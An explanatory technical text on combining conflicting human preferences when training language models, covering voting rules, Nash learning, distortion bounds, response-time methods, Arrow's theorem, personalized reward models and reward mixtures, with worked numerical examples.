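A beats B by 12 votes to 11, B beats C by 13 to 10, and C beats A by 15 to 8. Three established voting rules each pick a different winner. The Borda count picks C. Instant runoff, which eliminates the option with the fewest first-place votes and transfers them, picks A. Ranked pairs, which here discards the narrowest majority in the cycle, picks B.

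A maximal lottery allows the answer to be random. Let M(y, y′) be the share of people who prefer y to y′ minus the share who prefer y′ to y. A lottery p over responses is maximal if, for every other lottery q,

the average of M(y, y′) is at least 0, with y drawn from p and y′ drawn from q.

No other way of choosing a response would beat the maximal lottery on average. With the 23 voters, the lottery picks A with probability 3/11, B with 7/11 and C with 1/11. For example, against a rival that always answers A, B loses by 1 vote and C wins by 7, so the lottery's average margin is (7 × (−1) + 1 × 7)/11 = 0. In the three-response example, the lottery always picks A, because it always picks the Condorcet winner when there is one.

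Nash learning from human feedback, which Rémi Munos and colleagues proposed in 2023, applies this idea to whole policies. The developer trains a preference model that takes two responses to a prompt and predicts how likely people are to prefer the first. The policy then plays a game against other policies, in which each is rewarded according to how likely people are to prefer its response. Training aims for a Nash equilibrium, where neither player can improve by changing only its own strategy. In practice, the policy plays against versions of itself, with a penalty that keeps both players close to the base model. For one prompt with a fixed list of responses and no penalty, the equilibrium is the maximal lottery.

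The method needs the same anonymous comparisons as a pooled reward, but its preference model must predict which response is preferred in every pair instead of giving each response one score. Exact copies of a response don't affect the result, but near-copies can.

Nash learning can also disregard a large minority, as majority rule does. Kim, Zhang and colleagues (2025) point out in *Beyond RLHF and NLHF* that if slightly more than half of people prefer one of two responses, both Nash learning and the pooled reward give that response every time, unless there is a penalty for drifting from the reference model. Maximal lotteries can also lower a response's probability after some voters rank it higher.

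### How much average utility comparisons lose

Following majorities can also serve people reasonably well on average, if their choices are random in the right way. Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, measure the possible loss. They scale everyone's utilities to lie between 0 and 1, and assume that each person prefers y to y′ with probability

σ(η · (u(y) − u(y′))).

The parameter η describes how reliably people choose what is better for them. If someone picks a response worth 1 over one worth 0 99% of the time, η is log(99), or about 4.6. A method's distortion is the best achievable average utility divided by the average utility of the policy it produces, for the worst-case population and given unlimited data. A distortion of 1 is perfect, and a distortion of 2 means that people may get only half the average utility they could have had.

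The randomness in people's choices is useful because it partly reveals how strong their preferences are. Suppose mentioning the grant is worth 1 to poor students and silence is worth 0.1 to well-off students, with the other option worth 0 to each group. When η is 4.6, poor students choose the mention 99% of the time, but well-off students choose silence only 61% of the time because they hardly care. The mention wins about 51% of all comparisons, even though silence is better for 80% of students.

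| Method | Distortion with no limit on drift from the base model | Distortion with a limit |
|---|---|---|
| Pooled reward | At least about η for large η, at most of order η² | Can grow exponentially with η, or without any bound for some ways of sampling pairs |
| Nash learning | About η/2 | About η/2 |
| Best possible with one comparison per person | About η/2 | About η/2 |

The exact figure for Nash learning is (η/2) · (1 + e^(−η)) / (1 − e^(−η)), which is about 2.34 at η = 4.6. The upper bound for the pooled reward with no limit on drift is the square of this figure, or about 5.5.

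An example shows why no method can do better with one comparison per person. Suppose 19% of people value response a at 1 and every other response at 0, while the other 81% value a at 0 and every other response at 0.1. With η at 4.6, a wins almost exactly half its comparisons, and so does every other response. An algorithm therefore cannot use the comparisons to identify a as the better response on average, although its average utility is 0.19 and that of each other response is only 0.08.

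The pooled reward can do much worse when the policy must stay close to its base model. In a numerical version of the construction by Gölz and colleagues, 95% of people value responses a, b and c at 0.2, 0 and 1, while 5% value them at 0, 1 and 0. Response a is almost four times as good as b on average, but b beats c slightly more often than a does because the 5% strongly prefer it. If c appears in the comparisons a hundred times as often as either of the others, b therefore earns a higher reward than a. This does no harm if the policy can switch to c, the best response overall. But if the base model almost never produces c, a policy that must stay close to it can only choose between a and b, and the pooled reward favours b. Nash learning uses the direct comparison between a and b, in which 68% of choices favour a.

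This failure occurs only when the compared responses differ greatly from those the base model tends to produce. Developers often sample the compared responses from the base model, and Gölz and colleagues leave open how badly the pooled reward can do in that case. All the finite bounds also depend on people choosing less consistently when they care less. A well-off student who always notices that the grant is irrelevant, and always picks the other reply, would appear to care a great deal. If everyone chose that reliably, the distortion of even the best randomised voting rule would grow at least as fast as the square root of the number of responses.

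### Using response times

People tend to decide faster when they have a clear preference. *Response Time Enhances Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (Echenique, Fallah and colleagues, 2026) uses this pattern to recover average utility from anonymous raters who each make a single choice.

They rely on the drift-diffusion model, a standard account of quick decisions in psychology. A person accumulates evidence about two options, and the running total drifts, with random fluctuations, towards the better one at a speed v equal to their difference in utility. The person chooses when the total reaches a threshold b in either direction, so a stronger preference usually produces a faster choice. If response times are ignored, the model reduces to the Bradley-Terry formula, with a probability of σ(2bv) for the first option.

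To estimate the average of v across people, Echenique and colleagues score each choice as +1 or −1 and multiply it by a weight that depends on the response time. Very quick choices get a weight of roughly b divided by the time. They prove that the expected value of the average weighted choice equals the average utility difference, however much people differ. The threshold b is unknown, but they can estimate it from the distribution of response times, mainly the fastest ones. When utilities are linear in known features of the responses, the method finds the response with the highest average utility given enough data, so its distortion is 1.

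In simulations, the new method's error kept falling as the sample grew, while the standard fit's error stopped falling. A second test used 13,793 choices by 98 people between a smaller sum of money today and a larger one later. Each method's estimate was scored for its similarity to the average of preferences fitted to each participant separately, with a maximum score of 1. The new method scored about 0.998, and the standard fit scored 0.993 to 0.994. The improvement was consistent but small, because the standard fit was already close on this task.

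Raters comparing two long answers spend much of their time reading, unlike people choosing between two sums of money, so a slow reader might look indifferent. Echenique and colleagues discuss a correction for time not spent deciding. They also assume that everyone has the same threshold, so a hasty rater would seem to have strong preferences. Standard preference datasets do not record response times, so nobody has yet shown that the method works for training language models.

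### Answers in proportion to support

Kim and colleagues want the probability of each response to reflect the share of people who rank it first, rather than have one response win. The simplest way is to pick a person at random and give that person's favourite, a rule that voting theorists call random dictatorship. But pooled comparisons are not enough to work out how many people rank each response first.

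They do reveal an upper limit. Everyone who ranks a response first prefers it to each rival, so their share of the population cannot exceed the response's lowest win rate in any pairing. Kim and colleagues calculate this limit for every response and set the probabilities in proportion to the limits:

π(y) = u(y) / Σ u(y′), where u(y) is the smallest share that y wins against any other response.

In the three-response example, the limits are 0.6 for A, 0.4 for B and 0 for C. They add up to 1, so the policy gives A 60% of the time and B 40% of the time, exactly matching people's first choices. With the 23 voters, the policy gives A, B and C about 28%, 38% and 34% of the time, while their shares of first choices are 35%, 39% and 26%. Each response gets at least 79% of its proportional share. However, with M responses, no method that uses pooled comparisons can guarantee more than 2/M of the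 proportional share for every population.

Kim and colleagues tested the rule on 1,297 people's rankings of 20 films. People preferred the recommended film to a random alternative about 78% of the time under the standard approach and 77% under Nash learning, but both methods gave some people's favourites no chance of being recommended. Under the proportional rule, every film got at least 49% of its proportional share, but the rate at which people preferred the recommended film fell to 60%. The researchers also trained a small language model on preferences simulated by GPT-4.1, an OpenAI model. The trade-off was weaker there, partly because they measured the outcome with another set of GPT-4.1 judgements, which had their own errors.

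A developer can't have both proportionality and a guarantee that a Condorcet winner wins. Adjusting the formula to favour responses with higher limits gradually moves the policy from proportionality towards that guarantee.

Proportionality across many conversations may matter little to an individual user. In the three-response example, people who rank A last would still receive it 60% of the time, because the rule counts only first choices and gives B no credit as a compromise. The rule would also sometimes give a harmful answer if a few raters ranked that answer first. As an alternative for controversial questions, *Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback* suggests choosing a few answers that together represent people's views and listing them all in one reply.

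### What Arrow's theorem rules out

In 1951 the economist Kenneth Arrow proved a theorem that people sometimes take to mean that no fair way of combining preferences exists. The theorem is narrower than that. It concerns rules that turn people's rankings of at least three options into one collective ranking, and it considers four requirements:

- The rule works for every possible combination of individual rankings.
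- The collective ranking is complete and contains no cycles.
- If everyone prefers A to B, the collective ranking puts A above B.
- The collective order of A and B depends only on how people rank A against B. This condition is called independence of irrelevant alternatives.

Arrow proved that only a dictatorship satisfies all four, meaning that there is one person whose strict preferences always prevail.

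A reward model always produces a ranking without cycles. A developer who learns only from rankings and wants to respect unanimity without appointing a dictator must therefore let other responses affect how A compares with B for at least some populations. This happens with the pooled reward when removing C changes the winner from B to A. Better rules can limit such effects, for example by discounting near-copies, but cannot eliminate them. *Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback* recommends the usual response of relaxing the fourth requirement and comparing the many rules this allows. The theorem gives no reason to think those rules are equally bad.

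The theorem also does not apply to every way of collecting preferences. With only two responses, majority rule meets all the requirements if ties are allowed. If utilities are comparable between people, average utility ranks A and B using only people's utilities for those two responses, respects unanimity and has no dictator. Echenique and colleagues present response times as a way to obtain such utilities, but this avoids the theorem only if the times measure strength of feeling on a common scale. Asking for a single winner instead of a full ranking does not avoid the problem by itself, because a similar theorem applies to such rules.

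### Who chooses the rule, and who votes

The position paper that supplied the 23-voter example argues that developers should use social choice theory throughout training, from recruiting people to combining their judgements, mainly because training on diverse feedback already combines preferences, but opaquely. It argues that a deliberate process would probably be fairer, because it draws on more people, and more widely accepted. It might also improve accuracy on factual questions, since a varied group is less likely to miss something important. This last benefit depends on people making different mistakes, because a vote will not correct a misconception that most raters share.

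One objection is that somebody still has to choose the rule. With the 23 voters, a developer who had seen the ballots could make any of the three options win by picking the right voting method. Letting people vote on the method does not solve this, because that vote needs a method too. A developer can reduce the room for abuse by publishing the rule before collecting judgements and defending it by its general properties. Keeping the pooled reward is also a choice of rule, so the same objection applies. Shirali and colleagues call the decision "inherently a social and policy question rather than purely a technical one".

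It is also unclear why raters should count as voters. Citizens have a say in an election because they have to live with the result, but raters, whom developers have typically hired through services such as Mechanical Turk and Upwork, may not be affected by the system they rate. The position paper distinguishes raters from stakeholders, who are all the people the system will affect. It suggests selecting a representative sample of stakeholders, as citizens' assemblies do, or letting stakeholders elect representatives or delegate their say to others. Small children and others who cannot easily express their preferences might need someone to speak for them.

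Even with better recruitment, a rater's judgement may not show what the rater wants. Developers often ask raters to apply criteria such as helpfulness or lack of bias, so a rater may choose the response that fits the instructions over the one they would prefer for themselves. Counting such choices as votes combines people's interpretations of the instructions rather than their wishes. Shirali and colleagues warn against treating a trained policy as representing people's collective interests, even when the method for combining preferences is sound. The mathematical guarantees are limited in the same way. For example, Nash learning's bound on distortion applies to the average utility of the population that supplied the comparisons, not to users whose preferences differ from theirs.

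## Building a reward that depends on the rater

Instead of combining conflicting preferences, a developer can keep them apart with a rater-conditioned reward, r(x, y, u), where u is information about the person. The developer fits it with the same Bradley-Terry formula, using the reward of whoever made each comparison:

P(u prefers y to y′) = σ(r(x, y, u) − r(x, y′, u))

If u is a student's income, the college assistant's reward can rank mentioning the grant above not mentioning it for poor students, and the reverse for well-off ones. The reward still can't show whose preference is stronger.

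### What the reward can know about a person

| Information u | What training requires | What a new user must supply |
|---|---|---|
| Declared attributes, such as age or country | A survey of every rater | The same attributes |
| An identifier, such as "rater 412" | A record of who made each comparison | Enough comparisons for the developer to fit a new identifier |
| Earlier judgements | Several comparisons from each rater, linked together | A few comparisons |
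| A written description | A text about each rater | A text about the user |

Using a rater's earlier judgements requires no personal details. The developer only has to know that the same person made them, which is easy to record when raters work in batches. PRISM contains all four kinds of information. A language model can also write the description from someone's past choices, as a value profile that summarises what they seem to care about.

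In the simplest version, u is a single number for how reliable a rater is. Liu and colleagues describe models that multiply the reward difference by this number, β, which makes the probability σ(β · (r(x, y) − r(x, y′))). β is high for a careful rater and near zero for a careless one. Some versions let β vary with the type of prompt or the rater's background. But as long as β is positive, all raters have the same ranking and differ only in how consistently they follow it. Like calibrating each rater's use of a scale, this corrects for how people judge but doesn't represent differences in what they want.

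### Groups and individuals

If u contains only declared attributes, everyone with the same attributes gets the same reward, which is a pooled reward for that group. Suppose 70% of religious raters prefer an answer about bereavement that appeals to faith and 30% prefer a secular one. A reward conditioned on religion scores the faith answer higher by log(0.7/0.3), or about 0.85, for every religious user, including those who prefer the secular answer. With more than two responses, the Borda theorem applies within the group as it does to a whole population.

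Adding attributes makes the raters in each group more alike but the groups smaller. Crossing the five countries in the Community Alignment dataset with, say, two genders, five age bands and five levels of education gives 250 groups, with an average of about 14 raters each. A model can share what it learns between similar groups, but it cannot distinguish two people with identical survey answers. In *LoRe*, Bose, Xiong and colleagues (2025) object to predefined categories for this reason.

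Conditioning on an individual, through an identifier or earlier judgements, allows two people with the same age, country and religion to have opposite rewards. It needs more data from each person than conditioning on group attributes does. The two methods can also overlap, since someone's choices about religious or political answers may reveal their group without any survey.

### Separate models and shared models

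The most direct way to condition on an individual is to train a separate reward model on each person's comparisons. Dong and colleagues point out that this would in theory be the best approach if everyone supplied enough data, but few people supply that much. Bose and colleagues start from an existing reward model that represents each response by 4,096 numbers. Even the simplest personal reward, a weighted sum of those numbers, therefore has 4,096 weights to fit, which is far more than the comparisons a typical rater makes.

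Dong and colleagues test one version of a shared reward model. The developer puts the rater's identifier before the prompt and trains a single model on all the raters' comparisons. What the model learns from one rater about clear writing can improve its predictions for the others. But the identifier is an arbitrary label, so the model can learn what is distinctive about rater 412 only from that rater's comparisons.

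Attributes can go into the prompt in the same way. Words such as "aged 70" or "from Brazil" already have associations for a language model, which may help when data are scarce and may mislead when the associations are wrong. Liu and colleagues describe a more explicit alternative:

r(x, y, v) = vᵀ Θ φ(x, y)

Here v lists the recorded facts about the rater, φ(x, y) lists the features of the response, and the matrix Θ holds the effect of each fact on the weight of each feature. The developer restricts Θ to be low-rank, so the facts affect the weights only through a few combinations. The reward is available immediately for any new user whose facts are known, but it is the same for everyone who shares those facts.

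### A learned embedding with a generic fallback

A developer can also replace the arbitrary label with an embedding, a list of numbers that training adjusts for each rater. In *Personalized Language Modeling from Personalized Human Feedback* (Li, Zhou and colleagues, 2024), each embedding has a shared part and a personal offset:

e_u = e_0 + o_u

The system places e_u in front of the prompt as though it were a few extra words. If the person has supplied a written description, the system adds that too. The training loss for each comparison has two terms:

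−α · log σ(d_u) − (1 − α) · log σ(d_0)

d_u is how much higher the model scores the preferred response than the other when it uses the rater's own embedding, and d_0 is the same difference when it uses only the shared part. A value of α near 1 puts most of the weight on personal predictions. The second term makes the model useful for unknown users, because they get e_0, together with their description if they have written one. Li and colleagues train the policy directly, treating changes in its probabilities as the reward, while Dong and colleagues use the same two-term loss to train a separate reward model.

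Li and colleagues tested the design on the ten most active raters in a dataset of summaries. They replaced the raters' real choices with simulated ones, in which seven raters always preferred the longer summary and three the shorter. The trained model wrote long summaries for the seven and nothing for the three. Li and colleagues count the empty output as correct, since a reward that always favours the shorter text is highest at zero length, but a real person who likes short summaries is unlikely to want an empty one. The training data contained no empty summaries, so conditioning on the personal embedding had extended the preference well beyond the comparisons that supported it.

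With the generic embedding, the model wrote long summaries, much like a model trained without any information about raters. The second loss term uses everyone's comparisons with the identities removed, so an unknown user in effect gets a pooled reward, which in this experiment reflects the majority's preference.

In another version, Li and colleagues build each rater's embedding as a weighted combination of a few shared cluster centres. With 1,500 PRISM participants and ten centres, training requires learning ten shared embeddings, plus ten weights for each participant, instead of 1,500 separate embeddings.

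### Inferring a person from a few comparisons

An embedding tied to an identifier does not work for someone who joins after training. *Personalizing Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with Variational Preference Learning*, by Poddar, Wan and colleagues (2024), instead computes the embedding from the person's own choices.

An encoder network takes several comparisons by one rater and produces a bell-shaped probability distribution over a latent variable z, a list of numbers that represents whatever sets this rater apart. The system draws a value of z from the distribution and gives it to the reward network along with a new response. Training adjusts both networks to maximise

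average of log σ(r(x, y, z) − r(x, y′, z)) − KL(q(z | the rater's comparisons) ‖ p(z)),

where y is the response the rater preferred, q is the encoder's distribution, and p is a fixed bell-shaped distribution. The first term measures how well z predicts the rater's choices. Without the second, the encoder could assign every rater an isolated point, and the reward network would have had no practice with the values in between. The penalty keeps the raters' distributions close to p, so a new user's z is more likely to fall somewhere familiar.

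After training, a new user answers some questions and the encoder turns the answers into z, without any part of the model being retrained. In their language experiments, Poddar and colleagues imagine a user answering two to eight questions from a fixed survey. The users were simulated, and the researchers removed comparisons on which all of them agreed, so choices in ordinary conversations would usually reveal less about a user.

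The encoder's distribution also shows how uncertain the estimate of z is, so the system can choose the questions whose answers should reduce that uncertainty most. In simulated robot tasks, this method gave the same performance with half as many questions.

Personal rewards can also differ in scale between people with equally firm views, which makes it harder to train one policy for all of them. Poddar and colleagues replace the raw reward with the average probability that the person prefers the response to others in the data. This average is the person's own Borda score for the response. It lies between 0 and 1 for everyone, which puts their rewards on the same scale, but it doesn't measure who cares more.

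### Adding up shared directions

Recommender systems face a similar shortage of data. Each viewer rates only a few films, but a system can fill in the rest by assuming that everybody's taste is a different mixture of the same few ingredients. LoRe applies this idea to rewards. It learns B reward functions, R_1 to R_B, which everyone shares, and gives each person i a set of weights:

r_i(x, y) = w_i1 · R_1(x, y) + … + w_iB · R_B(x, y)

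The weights cannot be negative and must add up to 1. The developer fits the shared functions and everybody's weights together by minimising

Σ (1/n_i) Σ log(1 + e^(−d_i)),

where the first sum runs over people, the second over the n_i comparisons that person i made, and d_i is the preferred response's lead under that person's reward. Dividing by n_i gives each person the same influence, however many comparisons they made.

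For an example with two directions, call the first "religious comfort" and the second "practical help". In reality the fit doesn't name its directions, and one of them may blend several qualities. Ana has weights of 0.7 and 0.3, and Ben has weights of 0.1 and 0.9. They compare the two answers about bereavement:

| | Direction 1 | Direction 2 | Ana's reward | Ben's reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faith answer | 3 | 1 | 2.4 | 1.2 |
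| Secular answer | 1 | 2 | 1.3 | 1.9 |
| Lead of the faith answer | 2 | −1 | 1.1 | −0.7 |

The model predicts that Ana picks the faith answer 75% of the time and Ben 33% of the time. They disagree about which answer is better even though they share both scoring functions. A pooled reward fitted to equal numbers of their choices would give the faith answer a lead of only 0.16, which matches neither rater's preference.

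Because the weights cannot be negative, no rater's reward can favour a response that scores lower in every direction. This constraint makes the fit more stable when data are scarce, but the model cannot represent a person whose preferences oppose all the shared directions.

For a new user, the developer keeps the shared functions fixed and fits only the weights. With two directions, the developer has to find only one number, since the second weight is 1 minus the first. *Language Model Personalization via Reward Factorization* (Shenfeld, Faltings and colleagues, 2025) also builds each user's reward from shared base rewards and infers the combination from ten responses by the user.

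Even one number can be hard to estimate from a few choices. Suppose a newcomer with Ana's weights makes three comparisons, each with the same leads in the two directions as the pair above. She has a 42% chance of picking the faith answer all three times. The best fit would then put all her weight on direction 1, as if she had no interest in practical help. When Bose and colleagues applied LoRe to PRISM, new users had fewer than four comparisons on average.

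LoRe can also reduce the number of language models needed to produce personalized responses. Bose and colleagues cite methods that train one model for each of the B directions and combine them according to a user's weights, so a developer doesn't need a separate model for each person.

### When users are diverse enough

The developer has to learn the shared directions from the training raters, but some groups of raters don't provide enough information to identify them. If the developer knows Ana's and Ben's weights and learns their leads of 1.1 and −0.7, only direction scores of 2 and −1 fit both. But if every rater has Ana's weights, scores of 1 and 1.33 fit her lead of 1.1 equally well, and adding more raters like her doesn't help. For Ben, the first pair of scores correctly predicts that he prefers the secular answer, while the second gives the faith answer a lead of 1.3.

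Kang (2026), in *Personalized Alignment Revisited*, turns this into a general condition that users' weights must vary in enough ways to expose any error in the shared functions that would change which response is best for some user. Kang considers a system that, in each round, gives users what it currently estimates to be best and learns from their choices. If the condition holds, the total loss from giving people worse answers than their best ones stays below a fixed limit, however long the system runs. Otherwise, for a broad class of learning methods, the loss grows at least in proportion to the logarithm of the number of rounds.

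Kang writes that the relevant diversity is "not generic demographic variation". Raters from 75 countries would leave the two solutions above tied if they all weighed comfort against practical help as Ana does. Ana and Ben would separate the solutions even if they were brother and sister, because their weights differ. Recruiting widely may bring in people with different weights, but a developer has to check the raters' choices to find out whether it has.

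Kang's guarantees cover a fixed set of users whose favourite response always beats the next best by a clear margin, so they do not cover newcomers. Either solution above would serve a population of people like Ana well, and the lack of diversity would do harm only once someone like Ben appeared.

The guarantees also give little indication of how much data a real system would need. Kang simulated ten users with ten shared directions for 400,000 rounds. In the best of three runs, the last mistake came after about 103,000 rounds, or roughly 10,000 choices per user.

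### The cold-start problem

A system with little or no data about a new user faces the cold-start problem. Dong and colleagues test reward models with 30, 100 and 300 comparisons from each new user, which is more than most users would volunteer. Fitting new parameters for each user also takes computing time, so researchers have looked for ways to adapt a trained model immediately.

The simplest method is in-context learning, in which the developer puts the user's earlier comparisons into the prompt and relies on the model to infer the user's preferences from them. Dong and colleagues include a version that retrieves the three most relevant comparisons for each new question. But *Using Context Is Not Enough* (Wang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) found that models trained to use such examples may be little affected by which response the user chose. The researchers swapped the "chosen" and "rejected"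 labels in the examples, so that the prompt described a user with the opposite taste. Only 14% of the predictions that had been correct changed.

The examples did affect the models' predictions. For one model and dataset, adding them raised accuracy on the training data from 48% to 97%, but accuracy on new comparisons was only 53%. Wang and colleagues suggest that the models relied on shortcuts, such as recognising which questions a user had been asked before. The users were simulated, and the two models had only about 0.5 billion and 1 billion parameters, so larger ones might do better.

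Wang and colleagues propose test-time training, which stores the user's choices in the model's weights instead of its prompt. For each earlier comparison, the system updates one weight matrix W in selected layers:

new W = W + s · v (k⁺ − k⁻)ᵀ

The vectors k⁺ and k⁻ are the model's activations at the end of the chosen and rejected responses, v is a direction linked to higher reward, and s is the step size. After the update, a new response scores higher if its activations resemble those of responses the user chose, and lower if they resemble those of responses the user rejected. The update is calculated directly, without the slow optimisation of ordinary training. Scoring was 1.7 to 1.8 times as fast as putting examples in the prompt and at least six times as fast as fine-tuning a model for each user.

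Wang and colleagues prove that, in a simplified model with one such layer, reversing all of a user's choices exactly reverses how the update changes any predicted lead. In their experiments, swapping the labels changed 78% of the initially correct predictions.

Sun, Xu and Wei (2026), in *In-Context Reward Adaptation for Robust Preference Modeling*, keep the examples in the context but add the time each choice took. They prove that a simplified one-layer transformer, given only binary choices, can remain wrong about some new people however many examples it receives. This happens because the model averages the person's choices and applies a fixed linear rule to the result, but the relation between that average and the person's reward is curved. Response times help here as they do in Echenique and colleagues' work. Under the drift-diffusion model, with choices coded as +1 or −1, the reward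 difference equals half the average choice divided by the average time, so a linear rule works.

In a test with simulated people, the language model GPT-2 predicted 93% of choices by people like those in its training data but 69% of choices by people of a new kind. With response times, it predicted 91% for the familiar kind and 88% for the new kind. In a dataset of 42 people choosing between risky combinations of foods, response times raised accuracy for an unfamiliar group from 63% to 71% when the model had 16 examples.

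Sun and colleagues prove that a fixed linear rule cannot adapt to a new person from binary choices alone. They describe such adaptation as fundamentally impossible, but under their own assumptions an ordinary Bradley-Terry fit would recover a person's reward from enough of that person's choices, so the choices do contain the necessary information. Their remedy also averages choices and response times over many people who share the same reward, whereas a real newcomer supplies one noisy response time per question.

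Neither method helps with a user who has made no comparisons. The system can use a declared attribute or a written description instead, but without either it needs a default value of u. Li and colleagues' generic embedding is one such default, and it behaves like a pooled reward. With LoRe, a developer could use the average of the training raters' weights, which amounts to averaging their rewards. The developer therefore still has to choose an aggregation rule for users about whom nothing is known.

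## Mixtures and distributions of rewards learned without rater labels

A rater-conditioned reward needs information about the rater, but many datasets contain none. Developers can still look for disagreement in the comparisons. One approach gives each response a range of possible scores instead of a single score. Another fits a mixture of several reward functions, each of which scores every response.

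A mixture of reward functions can represent whether the same person values both of two answers, which a separate range of scores for each answer leaves out. Suppose half of bereaved users value the faith answer at 10 and the rest value it at 0, and the same is true of the secular answer. If each half likes a different answer, a reply that offers both will comfort everyone. If the same half likes both answers, that reply does nothing for the other half. Each answer has the same range of scores either way, but a mixture can distinguish the cases because each of its reward functions scores both answers.

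### Distributional preference learning

Siththaranjan and colleagues proposed the range-of-scores approach in 2023 and called it distributional preference learning. In the mean-and-variance version, the model gives each response a bell curve with mean μ and standard deviation σ. When a rater prefers response a to response b, the loss is

−log Φ((μ(a) − μ(b)) / √(σ(a)² + σ(b)²)),

where Φ(t) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below t. The loss is low when a score drawn from a's curve is likely to exceed one drawn from b's. The model draws the two scores independently, so it never learns which scores belong to the same person.

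The categorical version replaces the bell curve with a list of evenly spaced scores, u₁ to uₙ, and learns the probability of each score for each response. Its loss is

−log Σ p(uᵢ | a) · p(uⱼ | b) · h(uᵢ, uⱼ), summed over all i and j,

where h is 1 if uᵢ is the higher score, ½ if the two are equal and 0 otherwise.

The grant example shows how comparisons can reveal a spread in the value of a response. Suppose the assistant can also offer a checklist of deadlines, which every student values at 5. A reply with neither the grant nor the checklist is worth 0, so everyone prefers the checklist to it. Mentioning the grant wins 20% of comparisons against either reply, because poor students value it at 10 and well-off students at −1. Single scores cannot produce this pattern, because they would make mentioning the grant win less often against the checklist than against the reply with neither. A very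 wide bell curve comes close. The categorical version can match the pattern exactly by putting 80% of the probability below the score for the reply with neither and 20% above the score for the checklist.

The comparisons don't determine how far above the checklist that 20% should be. The categorical loss depends only on the order of the scores, so the distances between them come from the developer's decision to space them evenly. The method can therefore detect that people disagree about the grant, but it can't measure how much the grant matters to poor students. More data would not remove the spread, because the spread represents differences in hidden context rather than uncertainty from a small sample.

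### Detecting hidden context and avoiding risk

Siththaranjan and colleagues summarise the amount of hidden context in a dataset with

r² = Var(mean score) / (Var(mean score) + average variance within a response).

The first variance measures how much mean scores differ between responses. If r² is 1, the responses account for all the variation in scores. A lower value means hidden context accounts for more of it.

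The researchers tested the measure on HH-RLHF. Raters had judged half of its comparisons for helpfulness and half for harmlessness, and the researchers did not give the model the criterion used for each comparison.

| Training data | r², mean-and-variance | r², categorical |
|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness only | 0.89 | 0.63 |
| Harmlessness only | 0.77 | 0.53 |
| Both | 0.53 | 0.41 |

Both versions detected the mixed instructions, but their r² values for the same data differed so much that r² is useful only for comparing datasets under one version. A low value also doesn't show whether the hidden context is the rater's values, the instructions, carelessness or something else. In this test it was a sharp conflict between two sets of instructions, which is probably easier to detect than ordinary differences between raters.

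The researchers then used the spread to guard against jailbreaks, prompts designed to trick a model into giving a harmful answer. They measured how often each reward model scored a harmful answer above a safe one. Their risk-averse rule scores a response by the 1st percentile of its reward distribution, which for a bell curve is μ − 2.33σ.

| Reward model | Harmful answer scored higher | Accuracy on helpfulness |
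|---|---|---|
| Standard, helpfulness data | 52.4% | 72.6% |
| Standard, harmlessness data | 3.7% | 49.5% |
| Standard, both | 25.1% | 68.2% |
| Mean-and-variance, both | 30.5% | 68.4% |
| Mean-and-variance, risk-averse | 20.3% | 66.4% |
| Categorical, both | 32.1% | 66.2% |
| Categorical, risk-averse | 13.4% | 66.2% |

Both versions that learned a distribution did worse than the standard model until the researchers added risk aversion. Risk aversion works because a harmful answer scores well for helpfulness and badly for harmlessness, which gives it a wide distribution. The experiment tested only the reward models' scores, not the behaviour of a policy trained on them.

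Risk aversion can also penalise responses that help a minority. Mentioning the grant has a mean reward of 1.2 and a standard deviation of 4.4. A normal distribution with those values has a 1st percentile of about −9, although no student loses more than 1 unit. The large gains of poor students widen the curve, and the rule penalises that width.

Since 2023, researchers have worked more on mixtures of whole reward functions and on the extra data needed to identify them, such as the paired judgements that Shirali and colleagues use.

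### Fitting a mixture by alternating steps

A developer who knows neither the raters' types nor the reward for each type can use expectation-maximisation, a standard statistical method that starts with guesses for both and improves them in turn. Given the guessed types, it is simple to fit one reward per type. Those rewards and each rater's choices then suggest an updated type for that rater.

Chidambaram, Seetharaman and Syrgkanis (2024), in *Direct Preference Optimization with Unobserved Preference Heterogeneity*, apply it to language models. Their algorithm, EM-DPO, needs no facts about raters, but it does need to know which comparisons came from the same person. Like Li and colleagues' method, it trains policies directly, here one for each of K types. Let η_k be the estimated share of raters of type k. In the assignment step, the algorithm calculates the probability that rater i is of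 type k:

γ_ik = η_k · Π P_k(choice j of rater i) / Σ η_l · Π P_l(choice j of rater i).

Each product runs over the rater's choices, and the sum runs over all types l. In the re-estimation step, the new η_k is the average of γ_ik over raters. The algorithm then retrains each policy k on all raters' comparisons, weighting rater i's by γ_ik. It repeats both steps for a set number of rounds.

Suppose one model predicts that a rater will choose a faith answer 80% of the time, another predicts 30%, and each is initially assumed to fit half the raters. A rater who chooses the faith answer once has a 73% chance of fitting the first model. After three such choices, the chance is 95%. With only one comparison from each rater, the assignment of raters to models stays uncertain, and the models are harder to separate.

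Chakraborty and colleagues' worst-off method instead assigns each rater entirely to one group, so it treats a rater who is 73% likely to belong to a group as a certain member. Both this method and EM-DPO require the developer to choose the number of groups. EM-DPO also assumes that a rater's group is unrelated to the prompts they judge. That is reasonable if the developer assigns prompts at random, but PRISM's participants started their own conversations, and religious people may have raised different subjects from everyone else.

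### MiCRo and the error of a single reward

Shen, Yao and colleagues (2025), in *MiCRo*, fit a mixture without linking comparisons by the same rater. Their model is

P(y preferred to y′) = Σ w_k(x) · σ(r_k(x, y) − r_k(x, y′)),

where a network calculates the weights w_k from the prompt x. A question about grief can therefore draw on different reward functions from a question about code. The training loss includes a penalty that pushes the weights towards equality so that no function takes over. As a result, a developer cannot read the weights as the sizes of groups in the population.

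Shen and colleagues prove that if people fall into K groups with different Bradley-Terry rewards, the average loss of any single Bradley-Terry model is at least

2ρK · V + H.

Here ρ is a lower limit on every group's share, V measures how much the groups' average choice probabilities differ, and H is an entropy term for the randomness in the data. No amount of data or computing power can push the loss below this bound.

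A mixture does not necessarily remove this error. With only two responses, a pooled reward already predicts exactly what share of raters prefers each one, so a mixture cannot predict better unless the rater's group is known.

With three or more responses, a mixture can help even without that knowledge. In the earlier three-response example, the pooled reward mispredicts the share of raters who prefer each response in both comparisons involving A. Two reward functions, one for the 60% who rank A, B, C and one for the 40% who rank B, C, A, can reproduce the shares in every comparison.

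To work out which functions suit a user, MiCRo has a second stage called context-aware routing. The network now receives extra context, such as the user's instructions, demographic details or past interactions. For each comparison in a small new dataset, the algorithm calculates target weights:

new w_k ∝ old w_k · e^(−L_k/τ),

where L_k is function k's loss on that comparison and τ controls how fast the weights change. Functions that predicted the choice well gain weight. The network then learns to predict the target weights from the prompt and context, while the reward functions stay fixed.

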